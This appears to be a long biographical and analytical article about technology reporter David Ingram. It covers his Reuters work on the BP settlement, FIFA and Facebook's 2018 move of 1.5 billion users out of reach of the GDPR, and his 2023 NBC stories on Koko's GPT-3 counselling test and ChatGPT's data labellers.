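# David Ingram, technology reporter at Reuters and NBC News

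## Career from North Carolina newspapers to NBC News

David Ingram is a technology reporter at NBC News who works from San Francisco. He covered state politics for two North Carolina newspapers and Congress for a legal publication, then spent seven years at Reuters covering the Justice Department, white-collar crime and finally Facebook. He moved to NBC News in July 2018. Since 2023 he has written repeatedly about artificial intelligence, often about chatbots.

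Most public information about Ingram's career comes from his employers. Editors commonly announce a reporter's hiring or move in a short staff memo, and Chris Roush reprinted three such memos about Ingram on Talking Biz News, a website about business journalism. The memos are good evidence for dates and job titles, but Ingram's stories are a better guide to his achievements, because the editors were writing to welcome or thank a colleague.

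### North Carolina and Capitol Hill

Ingram's earliest known beat was North Carolina politics, which he covered for the Winston-Salem Journal and The Charlotte Observer. He then went to Washington as Capitol Hill reporter for Legal Times. Roush (2018), in *NBC News hires Ingram as tech reporter*, printed a memo in which David Firestone, managing editor of NBC News Digital, placed the newspaper work before Legal Times but gave no years for either.

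By 23 April 2008, Ingram was covering state politics for the Observer, including the presidential primary campaign in North Carolina. That day Jack Betts, an associate editor who kept a blog on state politics, linked there to a story by "Observer reporter David Ingram". Betts (2008) explained in *From one "Extreme" to another in presidential primary* and neighbouring posts that the state Republican Party had made an advertisement calling Barack Obama "just too extreme for North Carolina" because of remarks by his former pastor. The advertisement also attacked two Democratic candidates for governor for endorsing Obama. John McCain, the Republicans' presidential candidate, had asked the state party to withhold it.

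Ingram's move to Legal Times brought his reporting closer to legal news. ABA Journal's *District of Columbia*, a listing of legal blogs, gives the Legal Times blog's motto as "Law and lobbying in the nation's capital". His first assignment at Reuters was also to cover law and lobbying.

None of the three memos mentions where he studied, and no other reliable source on his education has been found. He is easy to confuse with a namesake who has worked for the same network. Auburn University's *MSNBC's David Ingram* (2015) profiles the namesake, an Auburn journalism graduate who worked as an overnight network producer in New York and won an Emmy for his part in NBC News's coverage of the aftermath of the Boston Marathon bombing. The dates show that they are different people. The producer graduated about six years before the profile appeared, in about 2009, and the reporter was already writing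 for the Observer by then. At the time of the bombing in April 2013, the reporter was covering the Justice Department in Washington. A third David Ingram is an editor at the Texas television station KBMT.

### The Justice Department and the BP settlement

Reuters hired Ingram in Washington in 2011 as its lobby and law correspondent. In a March 2014 memo reprinted in *Reuters shifts legal team reporters* (Roush, 2014), Reuters editor Howard Goller thanked him for two successful years as Justice Department correspondent, which puts the start of that beat around spring 2012.

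Another Reuters editor, Jonathan Weber, later credited Ingram with breaking the news of the BP oil spill settlement, in a memo reprinted in *Reuters names Ingram its Facebook reporter* (Roush, 2017). The spill began on 20 April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. Oil ran from the well for 87 days. By the autumn of 2012, BP had been negotiating with the US government for months. The Justice Department had accused the company of gross negligence in a civil case due for trial in February 2013, but it had filed no criminal charges.

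On 15 November 2012 Reuters reported that BP was about to plead guilty to criminal misconduct. Reuters expanded the story during the day. What looks like the earlier version, Fox Business' *BP expected to admit to criminal misconduct in 2010 spill*, cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the government would in return not prosecute BP further on the same charges. BP and the Justice Department would not comment, and Reuters said it did not know what misconduct BP would admit or how much it would pay. The fuller version, Fox Business' *BP close to agreeing record oil spill fine*, cited three unnamed sources. None gave a figure, but one said the criminal penalty would be the largest in US history. By then BP had confirmed that it was in "advanced discussions" with the government, but warned that it had no final deal.

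BP announced the settlement the same day. Kunzelman (2012) reported for the Associated Press, in *BP to pay $4.5 billion in oil spill settlement*, that the company agreed to pay $4.5 billion, including nearly $1.3 billion in criminal fines, and to plead guilty to charges over the workers' deaths and lying to Congress. This confirmed the guilty plea, the main point of the Reuters story. The Reuters claim of a record was also correct by the Associated Press's account, though the margin must have been small, since Reuters had given the previous record, a penalty against the drug company Pfizer, as $1.3 billion. The sum and the specific charges came only with the announcement.

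It is harder to establish whether Ingram "broke" this news, partly because he did not report it alone. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *BP To Pay Record Fine for 2010 Spill* (2012) gives the byline as Chris Baltimore and David Ingram. The society also listed reports by NPR and the Associated Press that BP was near a settlement, so competitors were at most slightly behind. The best sign that Reuters was ahead is a New Orleans Times-Picayune headline that attributed the expected guilty plea to Reuters, which newspapers seldom do for news they have obtained themselves.

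The same story shows why a Reuters reporter can be widely read but little known. Reuters is a news agency whose stories other outlets republish. China Daily ran the article that day as *BP to pay record fine for 2010 oil spill* (2012) and credited it to "Agencies". Neither of the Fox Business versions names Baltimore or Ingram, although one credits a colleague in London for additional reporting. A search for Ingram's byline will therefore miss an unknown share of what he wrote in these seven years.

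### New York and the FIFA cases

On 7 April 2014 Ingram moved to New York, remaining on the Reuters legal team. Goller assigned him to cover antitrust and legal stories for a wide audience. Weber later wrote in a memo that Ingram covered breaking legal news and then white-collar crime in New York, and called him "a major force" in the agency's coverage of the FIFA scandal.

FIFA is the world governing body of soccer. On 27 May 2015 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed a 47-count indictment against 14 defendants, nine of them soccer officials. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Nine FIFA Officials And Five Corporate Executives Indicted For Racketeering Conspiracy* (2015), the charges included racketeering, wire fraud and money laundering conspiracies in a scheme that had lasted 24 years. A case of that size keeps producing news long after the arrests,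 as more defendants appear, plead guilty or arrive from abroad, and much of that news first appears in court files.

A short article from March 2016 is a good example of the work. On a Monday, a federal judge in Brooklyn unsealed papers showing that prosecutors had charged Miguel Trujillo with a felony three days earlier. The papers tied his case to the soccer prosecutions but did not identify him further or set out the charges. The prosecutor declined to comment, and the reporters could not immediately establish who his lawyer was. Ingram, Raymond and Rosenberg (2016) built the story from two other details. Trujillo had waived his right to indictment by a grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether to bring serious federal charges, and defendants in US courts who do that generally intend to plead guilty. The court calendar also showed a hearing the next day at which he could enter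 a plea.

He pleaded guilty at that hearing. Reuters' *Florida soccer consultant pleads guilty in FIFA probe* then identified him as a 65-year-old Colombian sports marketing consultant living in Florida. He admitted that he had schemed to bribe soccer officials for media rights to World Cup qualifying matches and to arrange friendlies, and he agreed to forfeit $495,000. Nate Raymond wrote this second article, with additional reporting by Ingram and Mica Rosenberg. The two articles show Ingram as one of a small New York team that covered the case from day to day, but they are too modest to establish that he had a major role in the coverage.

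### From court files to Facebook

In August 2016 Reuters lent Ingram to its General News team, and on 1 March 2017 he took over the Facebook beat in San Francisco. Weber's memo explains why the agency wanted one reporter to concentrate on a single company. Facebook then had 1.8 billion users, and Weber called it "something of a nation-state in itself". He expected Ingram to work with the legal and cyber-security reporters and with bureaus overseas as well as with the technology team. (He also mentioned that Ingram was a keen runner and hiker and wanted to explore the Bay Area's bluegrass scene.)

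A reporter has far fewer rights to information from a company than from a government, even if Facebook may have resembled a state in size. Criminal courts work largely in public, with written charges and scheduled hearings, and a reporter who knows the procedure can read a waived indictment as a sign of a coming guilty plea without persuading anyone to talk. Government agencies also have to answer requests for records. *How to Build a Beat* (Weichselbaum, 2022), training slides by a law enforcement reporter at NBC News, recommends using the federal Freedom of Information Act and its state and city counterparts to get internal documents. Those laws do not cover private companies, so a reporter cannot use them to demand the minutes of a Facebook meeting about a new product or a change to its privacy terms. A lawsuit or a regulator may force the release of such papers, often years later. Until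 then, a reporter depends on what the company announces and what its employees are willing to tell.

Ingram had worked from both court proceedings and unnamed sources before he moved to California. Plea negotiations are secret until someone files the agreement in court, and the BP story relied on unnamed sources as much as most reporting on Facebook does. On the new beat he depended more on sources, since there was seldom a court calendar to follow.

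He stayed on it for sixteen months. In that time he also began covering Twitter and Snapchat and, in 2018, reported on how Facebook was preparing for a new European privacy law. On 27 June 2018, Firestone announced that NBC News Digital had hired him. He started on 9 July under the senior technology editor, Jason Abbruzzese, and spent his first couple of weeks in New York before continuing to work from San Francisco.

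### How he approaches sources

Ingram discussed his methods in at least one interview, an episode of the podcast *Coffee with a Journalist* that its publisher, OnePitch, dates to 21 April 2020. OnePitch describes the podcast as a series of conversations with reporters about their careers, beats and inboxes. The host, Beck Bamberger, is one of OnePitch's founders.

Bamberger asked Ingram whether public relations staff tend to block him. Ingram said they sometimes do, especially when he contacts employees "outside the official channels, which everyone knows happens". According to *How one tech reporter uses anonymous sources* (Roush, 2020), published two days after the episode, he added that employees sometimes pass such a message straight to the communications department. He said the press officers were doing their job, and he did not take it personally so long as they understood that he was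 doing his.

Ingram gave one example, without naming the person or the company. He wrote to someone who had helped him with earlier stories and said what he wanted to discuss. The person replied that they were not the right one to ask but thought they knew someone who was. Ingram was delighted, and offered either to call this second person or to have his own contact details passed on. About an hour later, the public relations team emailed him.

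The anecdote is minor, but it shows how this kind of reporting tends to fail when a source refers the reporter to someone else. A reporter can judge how far to trust a source who has helped before, but a referral takes the request to a stranger who owes him nothing and may have good reason to fear losing their job. It is safer for the stranger to forward the message to the press office. The company then knows what the reporter is working on, perhaps before he has learned anything.

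Reporters take that risk because a press officer gives the company's position, while an employee may know what actually happened. But someone in one department sees only part of a decision, and people who talk without permission sometimes do so out of a grievance. If the reporter also withholds the name, readers cannot judge these weaknesses directly. They have to rely on how many sources there were, how those people were placed to know, and how the company responded to the claim. The BP story cited three people familiar with the talks and reported that the company confirmed the negotiations but not the deal.

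## Facebook and European privacy law at Reuters, 2018

On 18 April 2018, a little over a year after he took over the Facebook beat, Ingram reported that the company was about to put 1.5 billion of its users out of reach of a new European privacy law. Facebook had already released the main document, a draft of its new terms of service, and it confirmed the change to Reuters the day before the story ran, so the story hardly depended on unnamed sources, unlike the BP story. Reuters labelled the article an exclusive. A privacy blogger, Dissent, credited Ingram when linking to it in *Facebook to put 1.5 billion users out of reach of new EU* (2018).

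The law was the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people the right to know what data a company holds about them and to make the company delete it. It also requires companies to be more specific about how they use data, and it lets European regulators fine those that break the rules.

### Cambridge Analytica and the Zuckerberg interview

Facebook was then in the middle of a scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on Facebook users through an outside app. The New York Times and The Observer broke the news in March 2018, and Facebook at first put the number of users at 50 million, according to DW's *Facebook says more users suffered data breaches* (2018). On 4 April, the company's chief technology officer, Schroepfer, raised the figure to "up to 87 million people" in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict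 Data Access on Facebook* (2018). Facebook did not know exactly how many people the leak had affected, and this was its best estimate of the maximum, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. Cambridge Analytica denied wrongdoing.

About 70.5 million of the 87 million were Americans, whom European law had never protected on Facebook. Privacy groups were already urging the company to give everyone the rights that Europeans were about to gain. Ingram and his Reuters colleague Joseph Menn asked Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, about this in a phone interview on 3 April. They reported in *Facebook CEO stops short of extending European privacy globally* (2018) that Zuckerberg agreed with the law "in spirit" but would not commit to it as a worldwide standard or say which parts he might leave out.

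Soon afterwards Zuckerberg made a firmer promise, telling reporters that Facebook would make "all the same controls and settings available everywhere", according to the marketing publisher WARC. But Facebook could offer these product features to a user in Nairobi without giving that user any rights under European law.

### How the change worked

Until 2018, Facebook users in the United States and Canada had a contract with Facebook Inc. in California, and users everywhere else had one with Facebook Ireland. The company had set up the Irish subsidiary in 2008 and benefited from Ireland's low corporate taxes. An older Facebook policy, *Some other things you need to know*, named Facebook Ireland as the "data controller" for everyone outside the US and Canada. A data controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and has the main legal duties to the people concerned.

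This arrangement mattered because Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers any processing of personal data "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's privacy regulators, later published guidelines on the article. The law firm Alston & Bird (2020) explained that the main consequence is that the article applies regardless of where people live or what nationality they have. If an Irish company is responsible for the data of a user in Brazil, it owes that user the GDPR's protections.

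Under the new terms, Europeans would keep their contract with Facebook Ireland, while users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would get one with Facebook Inc. A Brazilian user's account could look the same as before, but an American company would now be responsible for it. Facebook could not have removed Europeans from the GDPR's protection in the same way, because the law also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU.

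A contract does not fully settle whether the GDPR applies. Under the EDPB's guidelines, the law can cover some of a company's processing and not the rest. If staff in Dublin kept handling some Brazilian users' data as part of Facebook Ireland's own activities, that work might still be covered. So 1.5 billion is the number of people whose contracts would move, and only roughly the number who would lose the GDPR's protection.

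### The numbers and the fines

Ingram's figures came from Facebook's count of its users in December 2017. Insurance Journal's nearly complete copy of the Reuters story, *Facebook to Restrict Number of Users Protected Under EU’s New Privacy Law*, gives the figures by region.

| Users' region | Users, December 2017 | Contract before | Contract after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada | 239 million | Facebook Inc. | Facebook Inc. |
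| Europe | 370 million | Facebook Ireland | Facebook Ireland |
| Rest of the world | 1.52 billion | Facebook Ireland | Facebook Inc. |

Facebook had 1.89 billion users outside the United States and Canada, the "almost 1.9 billion" whom the GDPR would have protected under the old terms. It was moving four-fifths of them, or 71% of all its users, off those terms.

The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for the most serious breaches. Facebook (2018) reported revenue of $40.65 billion for 2017, so the largest possible fine was about $1.63 billion. For lesser breaches, such as a controller's failure to meet some administrative duties, the limit is 2%, or about $813 million. Ingram wrote that the maximum could mean "billions of dollars" for Facebook. That was slightly high for a single fine based on 2017 revenue, but reasonable as a forecast. The maximum would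 reach $2 billion if annual revenue grew 23% to $50 billion, and Facebook's revenue had grown 47% in 2017.

Ingram also wrote that the change removed "a huge potential liability". Moving users to the American company reduced the number of people whose treatment could lead to a fine, but it did not lower the maximum fine, which was 4% of worldwide revenue. A serious breach involving only Europeans could still cost Facebook the full amount.

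### The same settings without the same rights

Facebook told Reuters that it applied "the same privacy protections everywhere", whichever of its companies a user had a contract with. It said it was making the change because EU law requires certain wording in privacy notices. For instance, the GDPR requires a notice to give the legal basis for processing data, in terms that do not exist in US law. Facebook added that the change had no tax implications.

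Two Facebook executives had already made a similar claim in *Complying With New Privacy Laws and Offering New Privacy Protections to Everyone* (Egan and Beringer, 2018), writing that there was "nothing different about the controls and protections" that Facebook offered around the world. They had a good case as far as settings go, because Facebook was making its tools for seeing, downloading and deleting data available globally and planned to ask every user whether it could use data from other companies to choose their advertisements.

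The difference appears when users have a complaint. Suppose the users in Nairobi and Paris have identical settings, and both object to a use of their browsing history that no setting controls. Gizmodo Australia noted that Facebook collected such histories through the "Like" and "Share" buttons on other websites. The user in Paris can complain to a regulator with the power to investigate and fine the company. She can also sue in France, because Facebook's *Terms of Service* for Europe, dated 19 April 2018, let consumers in the EU bring claims in their own country's courts under that country's law.

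The user in Nairobi had previously been able to complain to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner or go to the Irish courts. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, told Reuters that the 1.5 billion users would instead come under more lenient US privacy law, which gives weaker protection to data such as browsing history. Under the July 2019 version of Facebook's *Terms of Service* with the American company, disputes went to courts in California. Facebook's total liability was capped at $100 or the amount the user had paid it in the past year, whichever was more, so for most people the cap was $100. Kenyan law might have overridden some of these clauses, but the user would have had to rely on Kenya for that, since she had nobody to complain to under Facebook's promise of equal settings.

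A promise is also easier to withdraw than a law. Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union of California had made this point to Ingram and Menn two weeks earlier, saying that for proper privacy protection "the law has to require it".

The loss to the 1.5 billion users can be overstated. According to Fortune (2018), privacy regulators cracked down on Facebook's use of face recognition in the EU in 2012 because users had not given real consent. Facebook stopped using it there but continued in most of the world, including on users in Africa and Asia who had Irish contracts from 2012 to 2018. Protections were therefore already unequal, and an Irish contract could do little to protect someone outside Europe. The GDPR's much larger fines might have made the contracts offer more protection, but Facebook moved these users before anyone could find out.

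A complaint does not guarantee a result either. One European user complained that Facebook had "forced" people to consent to its updated terms, because anyone who refused could not keep using the service. The Irish regulator examined the complaint in detail, but its draft decision favoured Facebook on a central point, according to Hunton's *Irish DPC Draft Decision Permits Facebook to Rely on Contractual Necessity*. Regulators in other EU countries can object to such drafts before they become final.

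LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, also changed its contracts. All its users outside the United States had contracts with LinkedIn Ireland, but from 8 May 2018 new terms moved the non-Europeans among them to the American LinkedIn Corp. LinkedIn told Reuters that all its users had the same privacy protections and that it had "simply streamlined the contract location" so that people would know which company was responsible for their data. This defence has the same weakness as Facebook's, because the location of the contract helps decide which regulator can enforce those protections.

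### How Reuters assembled the story

Terms of service are among the few legal documents a technology company must make public, and a reporter can read them much as he would a court file. Facebook had released its draft two weeks before Ingram's story appeared, so any rival reporter could have noticed the change of contract. Reuters did not explain how it first learned of the change. The reporting involved recognising what a change of company name meant under the GDPR, working out how many people it affected and getting Facebook to confirm it. Ingram found the LinkedIn example in the same kind of document.

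He wrote the story in San Francisco with additional reporting from Menn there, Padraic Halpin and Conor Humphries in Dublin, and Douglas Busvine in Frankfurt. His editor had hoped for this kind of cooperation with overseas bureaus when appointing him. The Dublin reporters probably spoke to the story's one anonymous source, an Irish official who did not know of any plan to transfer responsibilities "wholesale" to the United States. Reuters concluded from this that "Ireland was unaware of the change". One official's ignorance is weak evidence for a claim about a whole government, and the official may have been talking about something larger than a change to user contracts.

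The evidence for Facebook's motive was also indirect. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR*, another copy of the story, says the move showed Facebook was "keen to reduce its exposure" to the law. Facebook had confirmed the move but gave a different reason for it. The inference is sensible, given the timing and the size of the possible fines. But Facebook's explanation could also be true, because a company that wanted to avoid European privacy notices outside Europe would have had to make much the same change.

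### Reaction and the later move of British users

Other outlets took up the story within a day or two. Euronews (2018) reported it on 19 April, along with Facebook's assurance that it wanted to respect the spirit of the GDPR. Commentators were harsher. *Facebook again thumbs its nose by placing 1.5 billion users outside EU*, from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, contrasted the plan with Zuckerberg's earlier hints. The columnist Bershidsky (2018), in *Why Facebook fears Europe's new privacy rules*, took the plan as the best sign that Facebook's leaders were not really sorry about their handling of data. In MercoPress' *Facebook changes terms of privacy protection* (2018), Sylvia Kingsmill, a privacy specialist at the consultancy KPMG, called such moves "an easy way out" for technology firms and expected the public to hold it against them.

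Facebook later made a similar change for its British users, after the UK left the EU. By then Ingram was at NBC News. Menn (2020) reported the plan in *Facebook to move UK users to California terms, avoiding EU privacy rules*, citing sources briefed on it, and Facebook then confirmed it. Google had announced the same change that February, while Twitter kept its British users with its Dublin office. Facebook again said that people's privacy controls would not change. People familiar with the company told Menn that it was making the change partly because the EU's privacy rules were among the strictest in the world. This gives some support to the motive that Reuters had inferred in 2018, though it concerned a different decision.

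Facebook planned the British change for 2021 but made it two years late, after renaming itself Meta. Meta's *Updates to terms and privacy policies in the UK* dates the switch to 25 April 2023. A spokesperson said the new terms "don't change the way we treat UK users’ data", according to IAPP's *Meta to change UK terms of service, maintain data flows* (2023).

British users were in a better position than the 1.5 billion people in Ingram's story. The UK had kept its own version of the GDPR, and the American company became responsible for complying with it, so a user in London could still complain to a regulator at home. But Jim Killock, who ran the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, worried that the US government would find it easier to demand people's data from an American company. US courts have held that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches does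 not extend to foreigners abroad.

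## Two AI stories of 2023: a counselling experiment and the workers behind ChatGPT

AI became a recurring subject of Ingram's work in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a language model. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. In January Ingram wrote about Koko, an online support service that had used an older OpenAI model, GPT-3, to help write messages to people in distress. In May NBC News reported on the contractors who helped train ChatGPT.

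Only the first of these stories is clearly Ingram's. *Is Big Tech Using You as a Guinea Pig*, a commentary from the American charity Aging with Dignity, credits the Koko account to him but not to NBC. The technology site TechSpot, which summarised the May story at length, credits NBC News without naming a reporter.

### How Koko used GPT-3

Koko's users are strangers who give one another emotional support. When Vice's reporters tried the service on the chat platform Discord, a chatbot asked them to choose a topic, such as family or eating disorders, and to describe their problem, which it then sent to another user. While they waited, it asked them to pick a stock opening, such as "Sorry to hear this", and add a few sentences to help someone who had trouble loving themselves. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes Koko's promise to connect people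 with others who are "Not therapists, not counselors, just people like you". New Scientist's *Mental health service criticised for experiment with AI chatbot* (2023) reports that, by Koko's own count, more than 2 million people had used the service, most of them adolescents.

In October 2022, Koko gave the helpers a new option for a few days. A helper could still write a reply alone, or could choose to write it "With Koko", in which case GPT-3 produced a draft in seconds. The helper could send the draft unchanged, edit it or discard it. Koko used a version of GPT-3 with extra training to respond positively to posts about mental health, according to *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If the helper sent the draft, the recipient also saw a note that it was "written in collaboration with Kokobot".

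Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter on 6 January 2023 that the company had supported about 4,000 people in this way and used AI on about 30,000 messages. The second figure is ambiguous. Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* took it as the number of AI-assisted messages that people sent. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* says instead that Koko offered a draft for 30,000 posts and that helpers accepted about half the time, which would make it about 15,000 messages, or nearly four for each recipient. (Gizmodo's headline is also slightly wrong about the technology, since OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022.)

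### The ratings and the end of the test

Morris reported that recipients rated the AI-assisted messages "significantly higher" than those people wrote alone (p < .001). That p-value means that if recipients liked both kinds equally, a gap as large as the one Koko saw would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. It does not measure the size of the gap, and Morris gave no average scores in the posts that the press quoted. He also said that response times fell by half, to well under a minute.

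Both results are weaker than they look because the helpers chose when to use GPT-3. They may have accepted drafts mainly for posts that were easy to answer, or the helpers who liked the tool may already have been quicker and kinder. Koko could have ruled this out by offering drafts for a random half of the posts and comparing the two halves, but no such comparison appears in any of the accounts. The time saving is easier to believe, since approving a paragraph takes less time than writing one.

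In the best-known part of the announcement, Morris explained why Koko had stopped. He wrote that the messages no longer worked once people learned that a machine had helped create them, and added, "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty." Most readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users, who were upset when they found out. *Bot Therapy and Informed Consent* gives much the same account, in which users stopped rating the messages highly once they knew.

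Morris said this was a misunderstanding. He told Gizmodo that the "people" in his post were himself and his team, who had come to recognise GPT-3's formulaic style and found it "kind of sterile". He told Vice that users had known from the start, from the note on each message and an explanation when they joined. If he was right, the experiment produced no evidence about how users react to learning that a message came from a machine, and the most widely repeated claim was an impression among Koko's staff. That impression conflicted with the ratings.

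His correction also makes the ratings harder to interpret. If recipients read and understood the note, they knowingly preferred AI-assisted messages, which would be a striking result and little reason to stop. If they overlooked the note, the ratings are easy to explain, but recipients had not really been told that AI was involved. Morris said that recipients "could decide to read or not". Koko does not seem to have asked them afterwards what they had understood.

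### The dispute over informed consent

Informed consent means agreeing to take part in research after being told what it involves. In universities and hospitals, a committee independent of the researchers, called an institutional review board, usually reviews a study on people before it begins and decides what the participants must be told. Koko did not submit its test to such a board.

Morris argued that it did not have to. He told Vice that everyone consents when they use the service, and that a university would have classed the work as "exempt" research. He said Koko had deceived nobody, added no risk and collected no names, email addresses or other identifying details, and that it did not plan to publish a study. The law was less clear than some of his critics assumed. Gizmodo first reported that experimenting on people without informed consent was illegal, then corrected its article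 because review boards sometimes allow exceptions. It described private mental health services outside formal medicine as a legal and ethical grey area.

His strongest point was about risk. Koko's users were already getting messages from untrained strangers, and a fluent draft that a stranger had checked might well be safer than what that stranger would have written alone. But nobody knew in advance whether it would be. John Torous, who heads digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, told Gizmodo that GPT-style systems were untested in health care and could give inappropriate advice, and that people seeking this kind of help are vulnerable. The helpers had not been trained to catch subtly bad suggestions. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked whether Koko was leaving these volunteers accountable for any harm the drafts caused.

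Morris also said that the feature was opt-in, but only the helpers could opt in. The people receiving the replies had no say in whether GPT-3 would draft them and learned of it only when the message arrived, if at all. The psychologist Grohol (2023), in *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users*, called the note on the messages cryptic and pointed out that it did not explain how anyone could decline. The lack of identifying details protects users' privacy but does little to address the worry about what a message might do to them.

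Even the helpers probably did not understand the arrangement. Graber-Stiehl, who later interviewed Morris for a feature on AI in mental health, wrote that each suggestion came with the disclaimer "I'm just a robot", but that users did not know GPT-3 had written it. Koko's earlier bot had worked differently. *Towards an Artificially Empathic Conversational Agent for Mental Health Applications* describes a study of 37,169 people who joined in 2016, in which the bot searched for a suitable reply written by an earlier user and presented it as its own. Koko did not tell people about this either, and relied on a user agreement that mentioned research. Anyone who remembered the older bot would have had little reason to think "Kokobot" was a language model.

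Some of the ethicists' objections depended on what users knew. Luke Stark of Western University in Ontario accused Koko of deceiving its participants, an accusation that would be unfair if the notes were as clear as Morris believed. Art Caplan, a medical ethicist at New York University, was more careful. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, he called the facts murky and the test "highly unethical" if people had not agreed to it. He thought that people with mental health problems need an independent review as well as clear consent. Morris's correction does not address that objection, because Koko itself decided that its research was exempt. Morris conceded to Gizmodo that whether such work should go through a review board was "an important question", and according to Grohol he said the company's clinical advisers would meet to discuss it.

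### What Ingram's account added

Other outlets covered this story before Ingram. Morris, the founder, described the experiment in a public post on a Friday. By the following Tuesday, New Scientist had published an article, which Popular Science then cited in *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*. Vice and Gizmodo had both interviewed Morris. Grohol thought it unlikely that anyone would have found out about the experiment if Morris hadn't disclosed it, and he was probably right, because the users were anonymous and the only trace was a short note on each message.

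Ingram appears to have been the first to report few, if any, facts about the experiment. The details that Aging with Dignity took from his account (the October date, the drafts, the high ratings) had all appeared elsewhere. But he explained an obscure service to people who had never heard of it, as "a kind of free, digital shoulder to lean on", and carried the story beyond the technology press. Aging with Dignity, a charity known for its work on end-of-life care, would not ordinarily follow arguments on Twitter about GPT-3. In its commentary, the charity asked what was in place to prevent a repeat. It also stated flatly that Koko had not told its users, which Morris had by then denied.

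### AI therapy since the Koko test

Researchers have since run much more careful trials. In March 2025 Dartmouth College announced results for Therabot, a chatbot its researchers had trained on conversations written to follow good therapeutic practice. Symptoms improved about as much as studies report for ordinary outpatient therapy, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Among people at risk of eating disorders, concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% on average, significantly more than in a control group. The researchers still thought it critical that clinicians oversee such systems.

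Therabot's users know that they are talking to a machine. Valley News (2026) reported that the team deliberately gave it a cartoonish face and that, when asked, it says it is not a real therapist. Its good results therefore count against Morris's remark about simulated empathy, at least as a general rule. They do not show whether the remark holds for Koko, which had promised its users real people.

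*PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for online peer support, is much closer to Koko's design. Its participants found the tool useful, but several doubted that it belonged in such communities. One thought nobody who posts there wants a comment from an AI. Another worried that a person in crisis who found out a reply was AI-assisted might feel worse than if nobody had answered. The participants tried the tool as helpers and were guessing how recipients would react, so the reaction Morris seemed to describe in 2023 still needs a direct test.

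Reviews by independent boards are now easy to find in this field. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports that in June 2023, five months after the Koko dispute, a board approved the procedures for a trial of a generative version of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, and that every participant gave informed consent. Some studies do receive exemptions of the kind Morris claimed. *Patterns of Engagement With an AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health* reports one for a study of an app called Mental, but a review board made that decision. That study also only analysed anonymised records of what users had already done, whereas Koko changed the messages that people received.

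The Woebot trial also bears on whether users can be relied on to notice AI for themselves. Two-thirds of the people who had the generative version correctly guessed which version they had, but only one-third of those with the older, non-generative version did. If everyone had to pick one or the other, about two-thirds of both groups guessed "generative", so the guesses did not distinguish the two versions. Telling two chatbots apart is a different task from telling a chatbot from a person, but the result is a reason not to rely on the "tells" that Morris thought he could see in GPT-3's writing.

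Only a small part of what people use is research that goes through a review board. Psychiatric Times (2025) published a survey of reported harms from about 30 chatbots and online services, including Koko. The survey relied on news stories and anecdotes because nobody was monitoring such harms systematically. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* reports that two apps, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores without notice during testing, leaving behind more than 3 million users. Two apps that work through schools did far better. When testers simulated a crisis, a person phoned the guardian within 15 minutes.

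Regulators have paid most attention to companion chatbots, which Ingram later covered. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into their effects on children and teenagers, involving companies including OpenAI, Character.AI, Alphabet and Meta, according to The Washington Times (2026). The inquiry could change how companies design these products for minors, but it would not by itself make a service like Koko consult a review board before trying something new on its users.

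### What data labelling does for a chatbot

The May 2023 story was about data labelling, which ChatGPT's users do not see. Data labellers tag or rate examples used to train or correct an AI system. In the simplest case, a person marks which photographs contain a bicycle, and the system learns to find bicycles in new ones.

A language model needs labelling for a less obvious reason. In its first round of training, it learns to predict which words are likely to come next in a text. That makes it fluent, but a likely continuation of a question may be another question or a confident falsehood. So companies pay people to write examples of good answers and to compare the model's own answers. If the model gives two replies to a question about treating a burn, one recommending cool water and the other butter, a labeller marks the first as better. A second AI system trained on many thousands of these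 comparisons can predict which replies labellers would prefer, and the company uses its scores to adjust the language model. The labellers' judgments therefore also affect answers to questions they have never seen.

OpenAI had published some details about the people who did this for one of ChatGPT's predecessors. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how AI developers set their models' values, recounts that the company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI tested applicants partly on how well they agreed with its researchers when spotting sensitive content and ranking replies. About half of the contractors were in South-East Asia and 17% were in the United States. Nine in ten had a university degree.

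### NBC's contractors and Time's

NBC News interviewed two of OpenAI's American contractors. Alexej Savreux, a 34-year-old in Kansas City, said that a company could hire all the researchers it liked, but "without labelers, you have no ChatGPT. You have nothing." He earned at least $15 an hour and said the money had helped him out of homelessness. Jatin Kumar, a computer science graduate in Texas, saw the job as a chance to watch the technology develop and help make it more useful. In TechSpot's summary, neither man's account is simply one of exploitation.

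The work paid $15 an hour, without benefits. A contractor working 40 hours a week for a full year would earn $31,200 before tax, and American contractors normally have to pay for their own health insurance, holidays and sick days. OpenAI told NBC that nobody was available to answer questions about its use of contractors.

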